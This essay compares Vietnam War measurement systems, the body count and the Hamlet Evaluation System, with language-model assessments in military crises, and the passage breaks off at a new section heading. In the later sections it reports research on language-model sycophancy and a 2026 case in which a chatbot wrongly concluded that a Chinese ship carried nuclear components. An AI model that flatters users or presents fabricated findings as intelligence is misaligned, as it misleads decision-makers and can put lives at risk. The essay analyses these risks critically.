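# Where the comparison between Vietnam War metrics and AI crisis assessments breaks down

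## The Vietnam indicators and the comparison with AI advice

During the Vietnam War, the United States government tried to measure whether it was winning by using numerical indicators, two of which became famous. The body count was the reported number of enemy dead. The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), a computerised reporting system that began in 1967, graded the security and development of South Vietnam's hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village. The official most closely tied to both was Robert McNamara, who came from the Ford Motor Company and was secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968. He promoted systems analysis at the Pentagon, meaning the comparison of policy options by explicit and mostly quantitative analysis. The United States lost the war, and writers have cited its indicators ever since as a warning about officials who trust measurements over judgement.

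Critics of military AI now cite the Vietnam indicators too. They worry that advice from an AI system will look objective, and that commanders will rely on it more than they should and favor it over the views of people with local knowledge or political sense. Whether Vietnam supports this worry depends on what went wrong there and on how closely AI advice resembles numerical indicators. The resemblance is not obvious, because today's systems give their advice in prose, their workings are hard to inspect, they answer within seconds or minutes, and users can question them.

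Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, draws the comparison directly in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, which examines how military staffs turn missions into plans. His main case is COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts several courses of action for a commander to choose from. He accepts that such tools save time and wants armies to adopt them. But he argues that nobody can reduce war to mathematical estimates, and his main evidence is McNamara's body count. The dangers of AI he lists include overfitting (matching past data so closely that a model handles new cases badly), opacity, and the neglect of moral and human factors.

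The Vietnam example is only loosely related to the AI dangers it is meant to prove. By Gallitelli's account, the body count failed because units inflated it and because even an honest count would not have measured the Viet Cong's determination to go on fighting. Neither problem has much to do with overfitting or opacity. An AI system also has no career incentive to inflate figures, though the people who supply its information may.

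An older version of the argument concerned "big data". In *The Dictatorship of Data*, an MIT Technology Review article adapted from their 2013 book, Kenneth Cukier and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger presented McNamara as an executive misled by numbers. They granted that data are often poor or biased, or miss what they are supposed to capture. Their main fear, however, was that people would become "mindlessly bound by the output of our analyses" even when they had good reason to be suspicious. One of their examples is Google, which kept asking job candidates for school test scores long after its internal studies had found no link between the scores and performance at work. This complaint concerns what an organisation does with a result it has reason to doubt, so it would apply to a written assessment as well as to a score. That makes it the more useful of the two arguments here.

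### The body count

In a war with front lines, commanders can see much of their progress on a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a doctoral dissertation by an Army officer, begins with Normandy in 1944, where the Allies could count troops ashore, ground taken and Germans killed or captured, all of which contributed to the same victory. South Vietnam had no front line and the enemy was spread throughout the country, so occupying ground no longer showed that an army was succeeding.

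General William Westmoreland, the American commander, put attrition first. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, gave him several goals for the year. He was to raise the share of the population living in secure areas, deny the Viet Cong more of their bases, pacify the most important districts, and wear down the enemy "at a rate as high as their capability to put men into the field". Pacification was the programme to bring the countryside under the Saigon government's control, though officials never quite agreed on what it included. According to Daddis, Westmoreland treated these goals as a sequence, with attrition before the others.

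A strategy of that kind needs a count of the dead. The enemy's army shrinks only if it loses more men in a month than it recruits in the South and sends from the North. The body count estimated only part of those losses and did not measure replacements. Officials needed intelligence estimates to judge replacements, and they disagreed about the enemy's strength. The body count could therefore rise while the enemy's army grew.

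The units that did the fighting also did much of the counting. Gallitelli writes that they exaggerated enemy deaths and played down their own losses to please their superiors. Officers whose commanders judged them by enemy dead had an interest in a high count, and few people could check it. Newspapers printed the count every day. The war's supporters took it as evidence of progress, while opponents took it as evidence of the war's immorality.

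Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, shows how a commander could view such results. On 6 November, American artillery and B-52 bombers pounded suspected enemy positions. The Americans had inflicted 170 casualties, with one of their own killed and 23 wounded. General William DePuy, who had taken over the fighting, was extremely satisfied with the operation. Daddis calls American gains in those battles ephemeral. The troops were chasing large enemy formations through the jungle, but much of the Viet Cong's power came from a political organisation in the villages, which casualty figures did not measure.

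In 1977 Douglas Kinnard, a retired Army general, published *The War Managers*, a survey of the generals who had run the war. According to MIT Technology Review, only 2 percent of them considered the body count a valid way to measure progress. One general called it "a fake—totally worthless" and another wrote "often blatant lies". A third said many units had grossly exaggerated their figures, mainly because of "the incredible interest shown by people like McNamara".

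The survey is limited as evidence about the war years because it came out two years after Saigon fell, when a general could disown the body count without consequence and may have found comfort in blaming a civilian for it. Some of the men who rejected the measure in the survey may have believed in it in 1967. Still, the third comment also describes a mechanism, in which units inflated the number because important people wanted it. That mechanism works whether or not anyone in the chain of command thinks the number is true.

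### The Hamlet Evaluation System

HES was partly a response to the body count. *Sensing, Territory, Population*, Belcher's history of the system's design, describes how officials in Washington had begun to see by 1966 that killing to raise the count often worked against winning over the villagers. McNamara asked the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for a way to measure security and development in each hamlet. According to Young's *Computing War Narratives* (2017), the agency gave him a proposal within the week, and he approved it immediately.

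HES replaced the narrative reports that American advisers in the provinces and districts had typed until 1967. Few commanders read those reports, and nobody had a method for combining them. Some intelligence reports ran to hundreds of pages, whereas commanders could take in a statistical report at a glance. Belcher adds two motives that the usual story leaves out. Designers hoped that standard questions would limit the influence of American prejudice against the Vietnamese, and that statistics would offset advisers' habit of reporting too optimistically under pressure from above.

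In the original Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), used before the HES-70 revision, one American adviser in each district was supposed to assess every hamlet there each month, usually with a Vietnamese counterpart and often through an interpreter. There were about 235 districts and 11,355 hamlets, so each adviser had an average of about 48. He graded each hamlet on 18 indicators, three in each of six categories, from E (worst) to A (best). For economic improvement programmes, E meant that none had started, C that basic ones were under way and people were interested, and A that most were well advanced in response to popular demand. An A for military activity required a month without any enemy incident in the village, near the hamlet or on the roads to it.

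Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) converted the letters to numbers (A=5, B=4, C=3, D=2, E=1) in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, an evaluation for the Army. They then averaged the numbers to give each hamlet a score between 1.0 and 5.0. Hamlets under Viet Cong control had a separate category outside the scale.

Finally, officials totaled the population of the hamlets in each grade, using the figure on file for each hamlet, and divided by the population of the country. This produced the well-known percentage of South Vietnamese living in "relatively secure" places, a label that ordinarily covered grades A, B and C. The system's programmers had planned for a "nationwide indicator of progress" from the start. South Vietnam had no reliable census, so both the numerator and the denominator had to come from HES.

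Averaging gives good roads and schools the power to cancel out danger. Take a hamlet where all nine security indicators stand at D and all nine development indicators stand at A:

| Category | Indicators | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong military activities | 3 | D | 6 |
| Viet Cong political and subversive activities | 3 | D | 6 |
| Security and friendly capabilities | 3 | D | 6 |
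| Administrative and political activities | 3 | A | 15 |
| Health, education and welfare | 3 | A | 15 |
| Economic development | 3 | A | 15 |
| Total | 18 | | 63 |

The mean is 63 ÷ 18 = 3.5, midway between C and B. The hamlet would get one of those grades depending on the exact cutoff, and either counted as relatively secure. All its residents were then included in the national percentage rated relatively secure, although the adviser had marked the hamlet as unsafe on every question about safety. This case is extreme, since a hamlet that insecure would seldom have had flourishing clinics and farm programmes, but milder cases don't require such an unlikely combination.

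The security half of the advisers' worksheet was more reliable than the development half. Pool and colleagues tested the advisers' grades in the summer of 1967. Teams visited forty districts and questioned the advisers, who were promised anonymity. Vietnamese interviewers, most of them students from Saigon, separately questioned 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers turned these interviews into grades and correlated them with the advisers' own (a coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 none). On security, the advisers' grades correlated at .53 with both the hamlet chiefs' grades and the researchers'. On development, they correlated at .30 with the chiefs' grades and .14 with the researchers'. Across all the questions that villagers could answer, the advisers' ratings correlated with the villagers' at .07.

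Pool and colleagues called the security ratings highly reliable. They argued for reading the .53 correlation generously because the interviews were also noisy, and noise in both measures lowers a correlation. They also found that advisers were substantially more optimistic than other sources about development, but not about security. The headline figure hides this difference because it averages the better security data with the worse development data. If an adviser marks all nine development indicators one letter too high, the hamlet's score rises by 9 ÷ 18, or half a point, which is enough to move a solid D to the edge of C without any change in safety.

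The study states that it measured agreement between observers, who can agree and still be wrong. It was too dangerous to interview anyone in hamlets graded E or held by the Viet Cong, so the test left out the places where a mistake would have mattered most. Young also questions the study's independence, because its lead author had founded the company that held the contract and had been an important figure in an earlier Pentagon counterinsurgency programme in Vietnam.

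The evidence conflicts on whether advisers inflated their grades. Pool and colleagues found no sign of it. But in a taped 1968 conversation that Young quotes, General Creighton Abrams worried that "under the pressure of goals and targets" some people had leaned toward the better side of things, and he warned against looking only at the "A/B/C" and "A/B" hamlets. In 1969, an adviser told a congressional inquiry by John Tunney that after he downgraded four hamlets he met "a barrage of cables from Saigon" asking him to explain, and spent the next couple of weeks justifying himself. "It may be a long time in hell before I downgrade another hamlet," he said. He is only one unnamed witness. Timing may explain much of the conflict, because the researchers did their fieldwork in the system's first year, while Abrams and the adviser spoke after senior officials had begun to set targets in HES grades.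 Grades that were fairly honest at first may have become inflated once people had targets to meet.

The monthly letter grade also left out information. The worksheet had space for the adviser to record how confident he was in his report and to write a short assessment of the hamlet, with boxes on the back for topics such as corruption and the villagers' attitude to American troops. HES therefore collected some qualitative judgement, but the national percentage did not include it.

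### Two stories about McNamara

Popular accounts of how McNamara treated judgements unsupported by numbers rely heavily on two anecdotes. In the first, Edward Lansdale, an Air Force officer with long experience of counterinsurgency, tells McNamara that his list of factors in the war leaves out the most important one, the feelings of the Vietnamese people, which Lansdale calls the "x factor". McNamara pencils it in and asks how to measure it, but Lansdale can't offer a measure that would fit the list. In the second, Desmond FitzGerald, who ran the CIA's operations in the Far East, tells McNamara that the war is going worse than the figures indicate. When McNamara asks for his reasons, FitzGerald can offer only instinct, and McNamara stops asking him for briefings.

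Neither story is well attested. The first goes back to Lansdale's own recollection, which his friends repeated, and the second reached print through journalists, chiefly the columnist Stewart Alsop. Both come from the side of the man who lost the argument, their wording varies between tellings, and each has the neatness of an often retold story. They are fair evidence of how McNamara struck people who disagreed with him, but they deserve little weight as a record of what anybody said.

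A third story is a joke in which Pentagon officials feed every number they have into a computer, ask when they will win in Vietnam, and return after the weekend to find a card that reads "You won in 1965." Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* looked for its origin and found another version, in which the officials belong to the Nixon administration and the year is 1964. Gallitelli repeats the story in his warning about AI and correctly labels it apocryphal.

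Richard Goodwin, who wrote speeches for Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made the same point. In a passage that Nextgov quotes, he wrote that the things that mattered were Hanoi's intentions, the will of the Viet Cong, the politics of South Vietnam and the loyalties of its peasants. Because nobody could turn these into charts, "no serious effort was made to explore them", and no expert on Vietnamese culture sat at the conference table. Goodwin was a polemicist too, and "no serious effort" overstates it, since HES included questions about political activity in the hamlets. But he had worked in the White House, and his charge is more precise than the anecdotes, in which a secretary of defense hears a dissenter and brushes him off. Goodwin describes meetings to which nobody had invited a dissenter.

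### Many measures and no agreed use for them

In addition to body counts, the Army tracked population security, the training of South Vietnamese forces, the state of their territorial militias and, later, the opinions of villagers. Most histories, Daddis observes, hold that the Army could not measure its success by ground taken and simply fell back on counting bodies. He calls this an inaccurate simplification and wrote his study to correct it. He argues that the Army had a great many metrics and no coherent way to use them, and he titled one chapter "Measurements without Objectives".

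A news item from the time supports him. According to Nextgov, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 1967 that American strategists wanted a "victory index", a single statistic to reflect infiltration, casualties, recruiting, pacified hamlets and cleared roads. Senior intelligence officials had met in secret and failed to construct one, but had orders to keep trying. More computing would not have helped them, because weighing a cleared road against a dead guerrilla required a view of how the war would be won, and the government was divided on that.

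In Daddis's account, the Army had no agreed judgement about what progress consisted of and used numbers instead. If he is right, the lesson for AI is about the lack of such a judgement, rather than the familiar one about a bad metric driving out good judgement. An official with dozens of indicators and no theory of how they fit together can nearly always find one that is improving. Similarly, a staff with a confused idea of its adversary could keep asking an AI system for new accounts until it gets one it likes.

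In *Are We Winning?*, a history of how the American military assesses its operations, Mushen and Schroden (2014) take a view closer to the familiar one. They identify three main models of assessment under McNamara: body counts, HES and a series of statistical reports on Southeast Asia. They argue that the emphasis on quantity left no room for qualitative judgement and obscured differences between parts of the country. By the end of the war, they report, policymakers and defence leaders had dismissed the whole process as invalid and useless. That verdict was too sweeping if Pool and colleagues were even roughly right about the security ratings. Officials went from overrating the indicators to underrating them without asking, at either point, which indicator was good for which question.

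### AI assessments and unearned authority

A language model is an AI system that answers written requests in writing. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. They then train it further, partly on people's judgements of its answers, so that it follows instructions. To reply to a request, the model computes how probable each possible next fragment is, the system selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers can connect a model to search tools or classified documents, and many systems now work through a problem at length before they answer. The output is still text, and it doesn't have to include a score or a table.

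In this comparison, an AI assessment is a judgement about an adversary's actions, intentions or likely responses, written wholly or partly by a language model for people making decisions in a crisis. Suppose satellites detect a rival state moving missile launchers out of their garrisons at night. A staff officer gives a language model the imagery reports, the last month of the rival's official statements and a history of its exercises, and asks what the movement means. The model produces a four-paragraph assessment that the movement is probably defensive, with a list of signs that would point the other way and a prediction of how the rival would react to a naval deployment nearby.

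HES tracked the condition of the same places every month, and an adviser could at least in principle visit them. The four paragraphs are instead about one government's intentions in one week. Of the material from the Vietnam years, they most resemble the narrative reports that HES displaced, so it is a little odd that critics compare them to HES.

The critics' charge has two parts. One is that AI assessments will acquire unearned authority, meaning more influence on a decision than the source's demonstrated reliability on that kind of question warrants. Reliability on one kind of question does not justify authority on another. An honest body count would have been reliable on how many of the enemy had died, but its authority on whether the enemy would give up would still have been unearned. HES grades had earned some trust on security and much less on development. Similarly, a language model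 may summarise documents very well, but that is no evidence that it can judge a foreign leader's intentions. Under this definition, an adviser, human or machine, that is usually right about a certain kind of question has earned authority on it and ought to have influence over it.

The other part of the charge is the crowding out of qualitative dissent, which is disagreement based on judgement, local knowledge or political understanding that nobody has expressed as a measurement. Such dissent is crowded out when people do not seek it, voice it, hear it or give it weight once another form of advice is available. If the story about FitzGerald is true, he was no longer asked for his views. Tunney's adviser had decided not to voice his doubts. Lansdale did speak, but his point carried no weight because it could not be put on the list.

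Advice is crowded out only if it is neglected "once another form of advice is available", a condition that accounts of Vietnam often skip. Commanders were already ignoring the advisers' narrative reports before HES existed, so HES cannot have caused that neglect. Similarly, if a government in a crisis would never have consulted its regional specialists, its use of a language model has not crowded them out.

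### Authority that people believe and authority they must obey

The comparison with Vietnam tends to conflate two kinds of authority. People may believe a figure, which could be called believed authority. They may also doubt it but still have to report it, meet targets for it and argue in its terms, which could be called obligatory authority.

McNamara, the usual example of a believer in the numbers, fits that role imperfectly. He demanded the numbers, said in a 1967 speech that leaving unquantified what could be quantified meant settling for less than the full range of reason, and still defended body counts late in life. But Daddis opens his study with a White House meeting in December 1965, at which President Johnson asked whether victory was uncertain whatever they did militarily. "That's right," McNamara answered. "We have been too optimistic." He was telling the president that military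 effort might not be enough, more than a year before HES went into operation.

Kinnard's generals illustrate obligatory authority, subject to the earlier caution about hindsight. If only a few of them thought the body count valid, belief in it cannot explain why it continued. Units reported it because their superiors asked for it, and the superiors asked because Washington did. The adviser who would not downgrade another hamlet is a clearer example, since he spoke during the war. He had no faith in the higher grade, but he had learned the consequences of reporting a lower one. Even the White House could be in this position. *New Directions*, Hunt's study of pacification in the Nixon years, says that the president's staff considered HES findings vague and ambiguous and knew that claims based on HES scores provoked scepticism. The government kept making such claims.

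An authority that people must defer to can suppress dissent without persuading anyone. Downgrading a hamlet took weeks of justification, while upgrading one presumably took none, so the burden of disagreeing fell only on advisers who thought a rating was too high. Such an adviser keeps his local knowledge and may share it freely in informal conversation, but it stops appearing in the reports that other people act on.

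This affects which precautions could work for AI assessments. Commanders can warn their staffs that a language model makes mistakes, and training can make people less credulous, but both measures work by changing what people believe. They don't help an officer who already distrusts the model but whose headquarters requires her to attach its assessment to every briefing and to explain in writing whenever she departs from it. Her situation is then roughly that of the district adviser in 1969. Whether she objects will depend a good deal on how long the explanation takes and whether she also has to write one when she agrees.

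## Advice in prose instead of numbers

A language model could give the same judgement about the missile launchers in four paragraphs or in one line reading "defensive, 70 percent". The four paragraphs should be safer if officials trusted the Vietnam indicators too much partly because they were numbers, although people also overrate text for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Researchers have tested both tendencies in experiments.

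### What a number does to a choice

In *Does counting change what counts?* (2024), Chang, Kirgios and colleagues asked whether people decide differently when some features of a choice come as numbers and others don't. They ran 21 preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. The eight in the main paper had 9,303 participants and the 13 in the supplement had 13,936. Participants made managerial, policy and consumer decisions with trade-offs, such as choosing between two employees with different strengths.

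Knowledge at Wharton's *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision-making* reports that people consistently favored numbers over star ratings, bar charts and verbal descriptions that carried the same information. The researchers call this quantification fixation. They note that numbers can be hard to process but are uniquely suited to comparison, which every trade-off requires. It is easier to see that 70 is more than 55 than to rank "fairly loyal" against "usually dependable". Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* gives the example of a patient with terminal cancer deciding whether to have treatment. Doctors can put a number on life expectancy much more easily than on quality of life, so life expectancy may get more weight than the patient would want to give it.

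If the information is the same and only the format differs, the extra weight people give to numbers can't reflect extra reliability. That weight is unearned, although the experiments don't show whether people give numbers too much weight or words too little. The experiments also tested choices between employees, which are very different from decisions in a war.

The finding applies well to the body count and the national HES percentage. It applies less clearly to the grades of individual hamlets, because a letter from A to E works much like a star rating, and people gave star ratings less weight than numbers.

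How much an AI assessment crowds out dissent depends partly on the form of the other advice. In 1967 an HES percentage competed with an adviser's typed report. In a crisis meeting today, an AI assessment in prose would compete with a regional specialist's memo, also in prose, and neither would have the advantage of being a number. Judging by this mechanism alone, AI prose should crowd out less dissent than HES did. The advantage returns if the assessment contains a probability and the memo doesn't. Suppose the assessment gives a 70 percent chance that the movement is defensive, while the specialist writes that the general in charge of the launchers has lost favour with his president and may want to prove his nerve. Her point bears directly on the 70 percent estimate, but nobody can tell from her memo how far to lower it.

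Precision could make this worse. A reader may assume that "72 percent" was measured but take "about two chances in three" as a guess. A language model can produce either on request, and the more precise figure may not reflect any more evidence.

### What fluent text does to its reader

People can place too much trust in advice even when it contains no numbers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) compares people's confidence in a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions with the model's internal confidence, which is roughly the probability it assigns to its own answer. The difference is called the calibration gap. If readers think a set of answers is 80 percent likely to be right and the model's internal confidence is 60 percent, the gap is 20 points. The paper also measures the discrimination gap, which compares how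 well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Readers who saw the model's default explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A commander who asks for eight paragraphs instead of four may therefore become more confident in a judgement that hasn't improved. HES did not carry this risk, because a hamlet's grade was a single letter and could not be made longer.

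The study also tested a remedy. When the researchers adjusted the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. A written assessment can keep "probably" and "we have little evidence for this" next to the claims they qualify, whereas the national HES percentage dropped the advisers' notes on their own confidence. Such wording helps only if the model's internal confidence is a guide to the truth. Researchers can check this on quiz questions with known answers, but not on a foreign leader's intentions during the week of a crisis. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and readers who trusted a more accurate model to the same degree would overestimate its accuracy by less.

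More recent work suggests that misjudged accuracy isn't the only problem. Defense One (2026) describes a January study by Wharton researchers, which found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results or using their own judgement. Some relied on an answer even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Neither believed nor obligatory authority quite covers this, because the users didn't believe the answer and presumably hadn't been ordered to follow it. Convenience may explain it. A finished paragraph can go straight into a briefing, whereas somebody had to write the sentences around an HES grade and so think, at least briefly, about what it meant.

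The same article describes a February paper from Princeton on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The paper found that sycophancy gave people false confidence and kept them within their existing biases. A grading form could flatter an official only if the people filling it in chose to.

These experiments address different parts of the critics' charge. Quantification fixation is a tendency to favor numbers over words when both are present, so it is mainly evidence about crowding out. The effect of length appears when a reader has only the model's text, which makes it more relevant to unearned authority. Replacing figures with prose should reduce the harm from giving numbers too much weight, but it exposes readers to overconfidence in text.

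### Scenarios that read like forecasts

James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, is more worried about what AI prose describes than about its length. He distinguishes forecasting from foresight. Forecasting means using data and past patterns to estimate how likely near-term events are. Foresight means imagining a range of possible futures, without claiming that any of them will happen, so that planners are less surprised if one does. He thinks generative AI blurs the two, and he calls the result "synthetic foresight".

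Suppose a staff asks a language model for ten ways the launcher crisis could develop. Each answer gives motives, a sequence of moves and a consequence in a polished, consistent account. Johnson expects readers to treat these possibilities as predictions, and then as instructions, so they consider fewer options despite having more to read. Consistency is a poor reason to believe such an account, because language models learn to continue a text plausibly and are likely to produce consistent stories whether or not they are true.

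Johnson describes three ways this could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. If a model keeps generating a Chinese nuclear response to American naval activity in the Taiwan Strait, that unlikely disaster could come to seem normal, and planners may begin to plan around it. A model could also present an ambiguous act as evidence of hostile intent. Finally, each side could prepare for the attack described in its own scenarios, and the other could read those preparations as confirmation of its fears.

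His example of a misread signal is Iran's retaliation against an American base in Qatar in 2025. Iran calibrated the strike to avoid casualties, and human analysts understood it as restraint. He suggests that a generative system might have classed it simply as aggression. This is conjecture and may be wrong, because developers train language models on a lot of writing about signalling and limited retaliation. Researchers could test it by giving a model the information analysts had on the day.

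Johnson bases most of the argument on theory, earlier research on human judgement, and fictional crisis scenarios he developed with the help of language models, including ChatGPT. These scenarios can show how a failure might happen, but not how often. He also cites contrary evidence from a Taiwan crisis simulation that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, where participants delayed their decisions because they stopped to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. They were not treating the recommendations as beyond question, though Johnson counts the delay as a risk too, since a commander may need to act quickly.

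Even so, as Johnson points out, an AI assessment can include an explanation, which the Vietnam indicators could not provide. An official learned from an HES grade of D that a hamlet was in trouble, but he had to find out why, perhaps by asking the district adviser or someone who knew the province. A bare number can prompt officials to consult people with local knowledge, who are well placed to explain it. Officials who already have a convincing explanation have less reason to ask.

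### Is an intelligence estimate the closer precedent?

Leo Keay is much more hopeful about the same activity in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He expects future AI analysis to come from many specialised models, with one mapping the steps of escalation, another estimating military effectiveness, and another modelling how the adversary sees things. He thinks this would resemble "an amplified version of how national security staffs already operate". Leaders would still decide, but with far more scenarios to consider.

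Keay bases this partly on his own simulations of American nuclear strategy, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. He gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from wargames, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly, and runs the simulation hundreds of times under varying conditions. Nuclear first use tended to occur when a side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, rather than when the state itself faced collapse. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and few runs ended in a decisive victory. Keay reports that human tabletop exercises and political-military analysis led him to the same conclusion about when first use becomes plausible. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because he had already given the model findings from wargames.

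Johnson and Keay agree that AI can generate many scenarios but disagree about how officials will read them. Keay says that prediction is the wrong benchmark and that AI's value lies in mapping possible routes, which is what Johnson means by foresight. But Keay also says that officials often want forecasts from AI, such as which side will go nuclear or how the fighting will end. If so, some will read a map of possibilities as a forecast, as Johnson fears.

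Keay's method also brings numbers back, because hundreds of runs produce a distribution of outcomes that somebody will want to summarise. If 60 of 200 runs included nuclear use, someone could put "30 percent" on a briefing slide. That figure would measure how often one model, given one set of documents and instructions, wrote that ending, but an official could easily take it for the chance of nuclear war. HES similarly turned advisers' judgements into a percentage by averaging their grades.

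Apart from such summaries, a written intelligence estimate is a closer precedent for an AI assessment than a body count is. Both use prose, combine fragments of evidence with judgement, and try to explain what an adversary intends. Past intelligence failures are also more relevant than failures of measurement. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts knew that playing down Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes would anger their superiors, and the written assessments overstated what he had. The pressure was close to what Tunney's adviser described in 1969, but it affected written judgements, with no grades or other metrics involved.

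The precedent is less reassuring than Keay makes it sound. An intelligence report has some authority because an analyst with access to the sources writes it, colleagues and supervisors may challenge it, and a reader with doubts can telephone someone who has to defend it. Officers learn over the years how far to trust such reports. A language model can reproduce their headings, tone and careful qualifications without anyone having done that work. Officers then trust its output because of their experience with earlier reports, even though that experience gives them no reason to.

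### The report on the Chinese ship

Something like this reportedly happened in spring 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

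Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives one of the fuller retellings of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They called off the operation after discovering that the analyst had used AI to prepare the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

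Nearly all of this comes from people CNN did not name. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which carried the AFP news agency's version, counts four of them. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* attributes the account of preparations to board the ship to two of them. AFP attributes the best-known quotations, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", to a single source, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to two. Either way, the claim about war is one insider's opinion of what China would have done.

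The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond. The government has therefore not publicly confirmed or denied the story. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

It could not establish which chatbot the analyst used, either. In Ynet's version the system drew on signals intelligence in government databases, which would point to a tool with access to classified networks, but in the Indian Express version the analyst fed the classified material to the chatbot. The distinction may matter less than it seems. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

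If the account is right, the analyst and the officers who prepared the boarding trusted the finding for different reasons. The analyst knew it came from a chatbot and passed it on anyway. That may have been automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite available evidence against it, although TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that outsiders don't know whether the analyst realised the chatbot had added its own interpretation. The officers apparently didn't know about the AI until they looked again, so they can't have been deferring to it. They trusted a format that, as Ynet puts it, military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable.

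Everyone who read an HES percentage in the Vietnam War knew that it came from HES, and by the Nixon years people were sceptical of claims based on HES scores for that reason. Readers can't apply the same scepticism to a document if they don't know that AI wrote it. If the report had carried a visible note on how the analyst used the chatbot, the officers would at least have known that there was something to check. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

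The incident is limited as evidence against AI prose. The error concerned a factual question, the contents of some containers, rather than Beijing's intentions. Intelligence agencies have made similar mistakes without chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none. The accounts of the 2026 case also don't mention anyone whose doubts about the report were ignored, so they provide evidence of unearned authority but not of crowding out. The officials who took a second look were able to stop the operation.

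It may not be an isolated case. One of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, and several said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Even rare errors matter because the tools are so widely used. TechRadar reported that more than 1.3 million personnel had used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service, entering tens of millions of prompts within five months. Most of those prompts were presumably routine, but if one in a million led to a serious false report, there would have been dozens of such reports.

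### Leaving judgement out and imitating it

HES had no grade for Hanoi's intentions, and McNamara's list had no place for Lansdale's x factor, so a critic could point to what each format left out. AI prose has no such restriction. A language model can write about an army's morale, a leader's fear of a coup or a village's resentment of its officials as easily as about missile launchers.

Advice in prose is an improvement on the Vietnam indicators. A language model can combine narrative reports, which commanders in Vietnam had no way to do. It could have read typed reports from all 235 or so districts every month and written two pages on what they had in common, without turning anyone's observations into a letter grade. An official who would never have opened the reports might have read the two pages. In that setting, AI would have brought qualitative judgement back into a discussion that had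 excluded it.

A model's summary of prose reports could omit important details. Suppose 230 advisers wrote that their districts were calm, and five wrote that local officials had quietly begun moving their families to Saigon. A summary of what most reports said would leave out those five, which might have contained the most important news of the month. A staff could ask the model to list unusual reports separately, but someone would have to think of asking for that.

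The problem is more serious when the file contains no local knowledge. A model asked about morale can still write a competent paragraph by drawing on what people have written about other armies in other wars, and that paragraph may sound much like one from an officer who has spent a year with the troops. HES advisers, who each covered some 48 hamlets, must often have guessed too, but their form recorded a guess only as a letter, which no reader could have mistaken for an account of village politics.

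HES could displace qualitative judgement by excluding it, whereas an AI assessment could displace it by imitating it, which is harder for a dissenter to fight. If the official picture has nothing about politics, a specialist can say so, and the chair has a reason to hear her. But if it already has a fluent section on politics, she has to show both that the section is wrong and that the meeting needs another opinion on a subject the participants think is covered. Often she won't get the chance, because the organiser saw that section and didn't invite her. Her dissent is lost because nobody seeks it, much as in the meetings Goodwin described, except that here the participants believe they have taken politics into account.

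AI may also change how specialists work. Defense One quotes a warning that it can discourage experienced analysts from using the "gut feeling" strategies they need to identify rare exceptions. An analyst in FitzGerald's position, who sensed that the war was going badly but couldn't say why, would face a machine that can always produce reasons. A language model might also have helped him turn his unease into an argument that McNamara would have listened to. But it could do the same for any hunch, including a bad one, so a well-argued memo would no longer be much evidence that its author knew something.

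A staff can check for imitation by giving the model the same question twice, once with the reports from people on the scene and once without them. If the paragraph on morale is nearly the same both times, the local reports contributed little to it, and the staff should call the people who wrote them.

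## What can be inspected in a scoring formula and in a language model

The Vietnam indicators differed in how open they were to inspection. An officer who doubted a grade from the original HES could ask for the adviser's worksheet and redo the sum, which he couldn't do with a language model's four paragraphs about missile launchers. The body count could also be re-added, but that wouldn't have revealed its errors, which lay in the units' reports. The version of HES that replaced the original in 1970 was harder to inspect, and in some ways it resembles an AI system.

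### Checking a grade by hand

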